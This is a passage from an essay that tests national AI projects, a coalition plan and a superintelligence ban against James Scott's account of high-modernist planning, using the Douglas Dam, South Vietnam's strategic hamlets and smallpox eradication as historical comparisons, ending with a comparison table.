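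National security weakened that restraint. In 1941 Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee opposed the Douglas Dam because it would flood good farmland, and he was winning the argument until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Congress then approved the dam within weeks, despite the loss to the valley's farmers, and the TVA finished it in little more than a year. The wartime need was real, and the dam was useful. The region's electricity was used to make aluminium for aircraft and to enrich uranium at Oak Ridge.

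The strategic hamlets of South Vietnam turned out far worse. Scott mentions "villagization in Vietnam" only in passing, as an example of high modernism on the right. In early 1962 the government of Ngo Dinh Diem, with American support, began gathering peasants into fortified villages. The fences were meant to cut communist guerrillas off from food and recruits, and the government promised the villagers schools, clinics and local elections. In the first large operation, north of Saigon, about 70 families agreed to move. Soldiers forced out roughly 140 more and burned the houses left behind.

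By the end of September 1962, the government said that over 4 million people, a third of the population, lived in strategic hamlets. Officials under pressure to meet targets had reported many hamlets as complete when they had little more than a fence. According to the journalist Stanley Karnow, one of the officers supervising the programme was a secret communist agent who rushed it to anger the peasants. Nobody in the villages could publish the true figures or vote the officials out. Much of the programme collapsed within months of Diem's overthrow and death in November 1963.

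The hamlets also failed at security, so their security purpose did not excuse them. They gave villagers a new grievance, and the false reports kept officials in Saigon and Washington from noticing the failure in time. An AGI project could fail the same way if only its leaders could see the test results and they wanted to hear that the next model was safe.

In both cases, a threat from an enemy made the planning easier to justify and harder to resist, though two cases cannot prove a rule and South Vietnam was a poor country in a civil war. People in the Tennessee Valley had courts, newspapers and a senator, all of which the Vietnamese peasants lacked. The American voters who helped pay for the hamlets did not live in them. States outside an AI coalition would have more protection than those peasants because they have their own governments, but they would still be living under a security plan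 that other countries' voters had approved.

### Would any large plan fit?

If every ambitious public programme counted as high modernist under Scott's test, we would learn nothing useful about AI by applying it. Farrell partly accepts this objection. He thinks Scott was better at explaining failures than at offering an alternative, and he quotes the economist Suresh Naidu, who argues that nobody can take Scott too seriously and still hope for a complex, technologically advanced society. Naidu wants to build high modernism "better and different".

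But some very large plans pass most of the test. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox, relying at first on mass vaccination. Health workers in Nigeria who were short of vaccine found they could stop outbreaks by tracing each case and vaccinating the people around it. The organisation adopted their method, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. The goal was global, but it was narrow and anyone could check whether it had been met, and the planners learned from people in the field. The campaign did resemble Scott's disasters in parts of South Asia, where some teams vaccinated people by force.

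A global ban on superintelligence is harder to classify. Supporters of a ban also rely on experts' forecasts and ask for sacrifices now, since medicines that superintelligence might have discovered would come later or never. Inspectors would have to check large data centres and track advanced chips around the world. If better algorithms eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, enforcement might have to extend to private homes and offices. A permanent world authority with that power would match Scott's second element quite well and would threaten the private sphere he describes.

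Unlike the two plans, a ban is meant to prevent a transformation of society, so its supporters need no design for the world that follows. They can also argue for it in public and ask legislatures to ratify it, whereas a national project needs secrecy to protect its lead. The Future of Life Institute's version would lapse once scientists and the public were satisfied.

In the last chapter of *Seeing Like a State*, Scott advises planners to take small steps, prefer steps they can undo, expect surprises and leave room for other people's inventiveness. Governments could repeal a ban, though an entrenched inspectorate might resist. Nobody could be sure of undoing superintelligence, or of recovering an AI project they had traded away. Amodei's pacing plan follows Scott's advice better than his 2024 strategy did, because it would bring in outside evaluators and slow each advance enough for people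 to learn from the last one. Amodei also writes in the plan that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

So neither plan is high modernist as a whole. Aschenbrenner's project could produce the concentrated power that Scott feared, but it aims at survival more than improvement. Amodei has a reformer's ambition, but would keep most of the barriers in place at home. The resemblance to high modernism is much closer for countries outside. In the table below, "fit" means that a plan matches a condition Scott thought dangerous. For the three barriers, it means that the plan overrides them.

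| Scott's condition | National project, in the United States | Coalition plan, in member countries | Either plan, in states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident design for society | Partial fit: sure of the forecast, but no design | Partial fit: a known destination, with many hedges | Partial fit: one settlement meant for everyone |
| Unrestrained state power | Partial fit: legal limits stay, but secrecy weakens them | Misfit: new laws would limit governments' use of AI | Fit: military superiority and no independent judge |
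| Society unable to resist | Misfit at the start; fit if AI replaces officials and soldiers | Misfit while labs, courts and the press stay independent | Fit once a state has closed its own project |
| Private sphere overridden | Partial fit: mainly the project's staff | Misfit: a ban on domestic mass surveillance | Misfit: Amodei would require safeguards against AI repression |
| Private economy overridden | Partial fit: one industry merges and civilian markets come later | Misfit: companies stay separate | Partial fit: access to chips depends on the coalition |
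| Representative institutions bypassed | Partial fit: Congress pays for the work but may see little of it | Misfit: legislatures write the rules | Fit: outsiders cannot vote on the terms |
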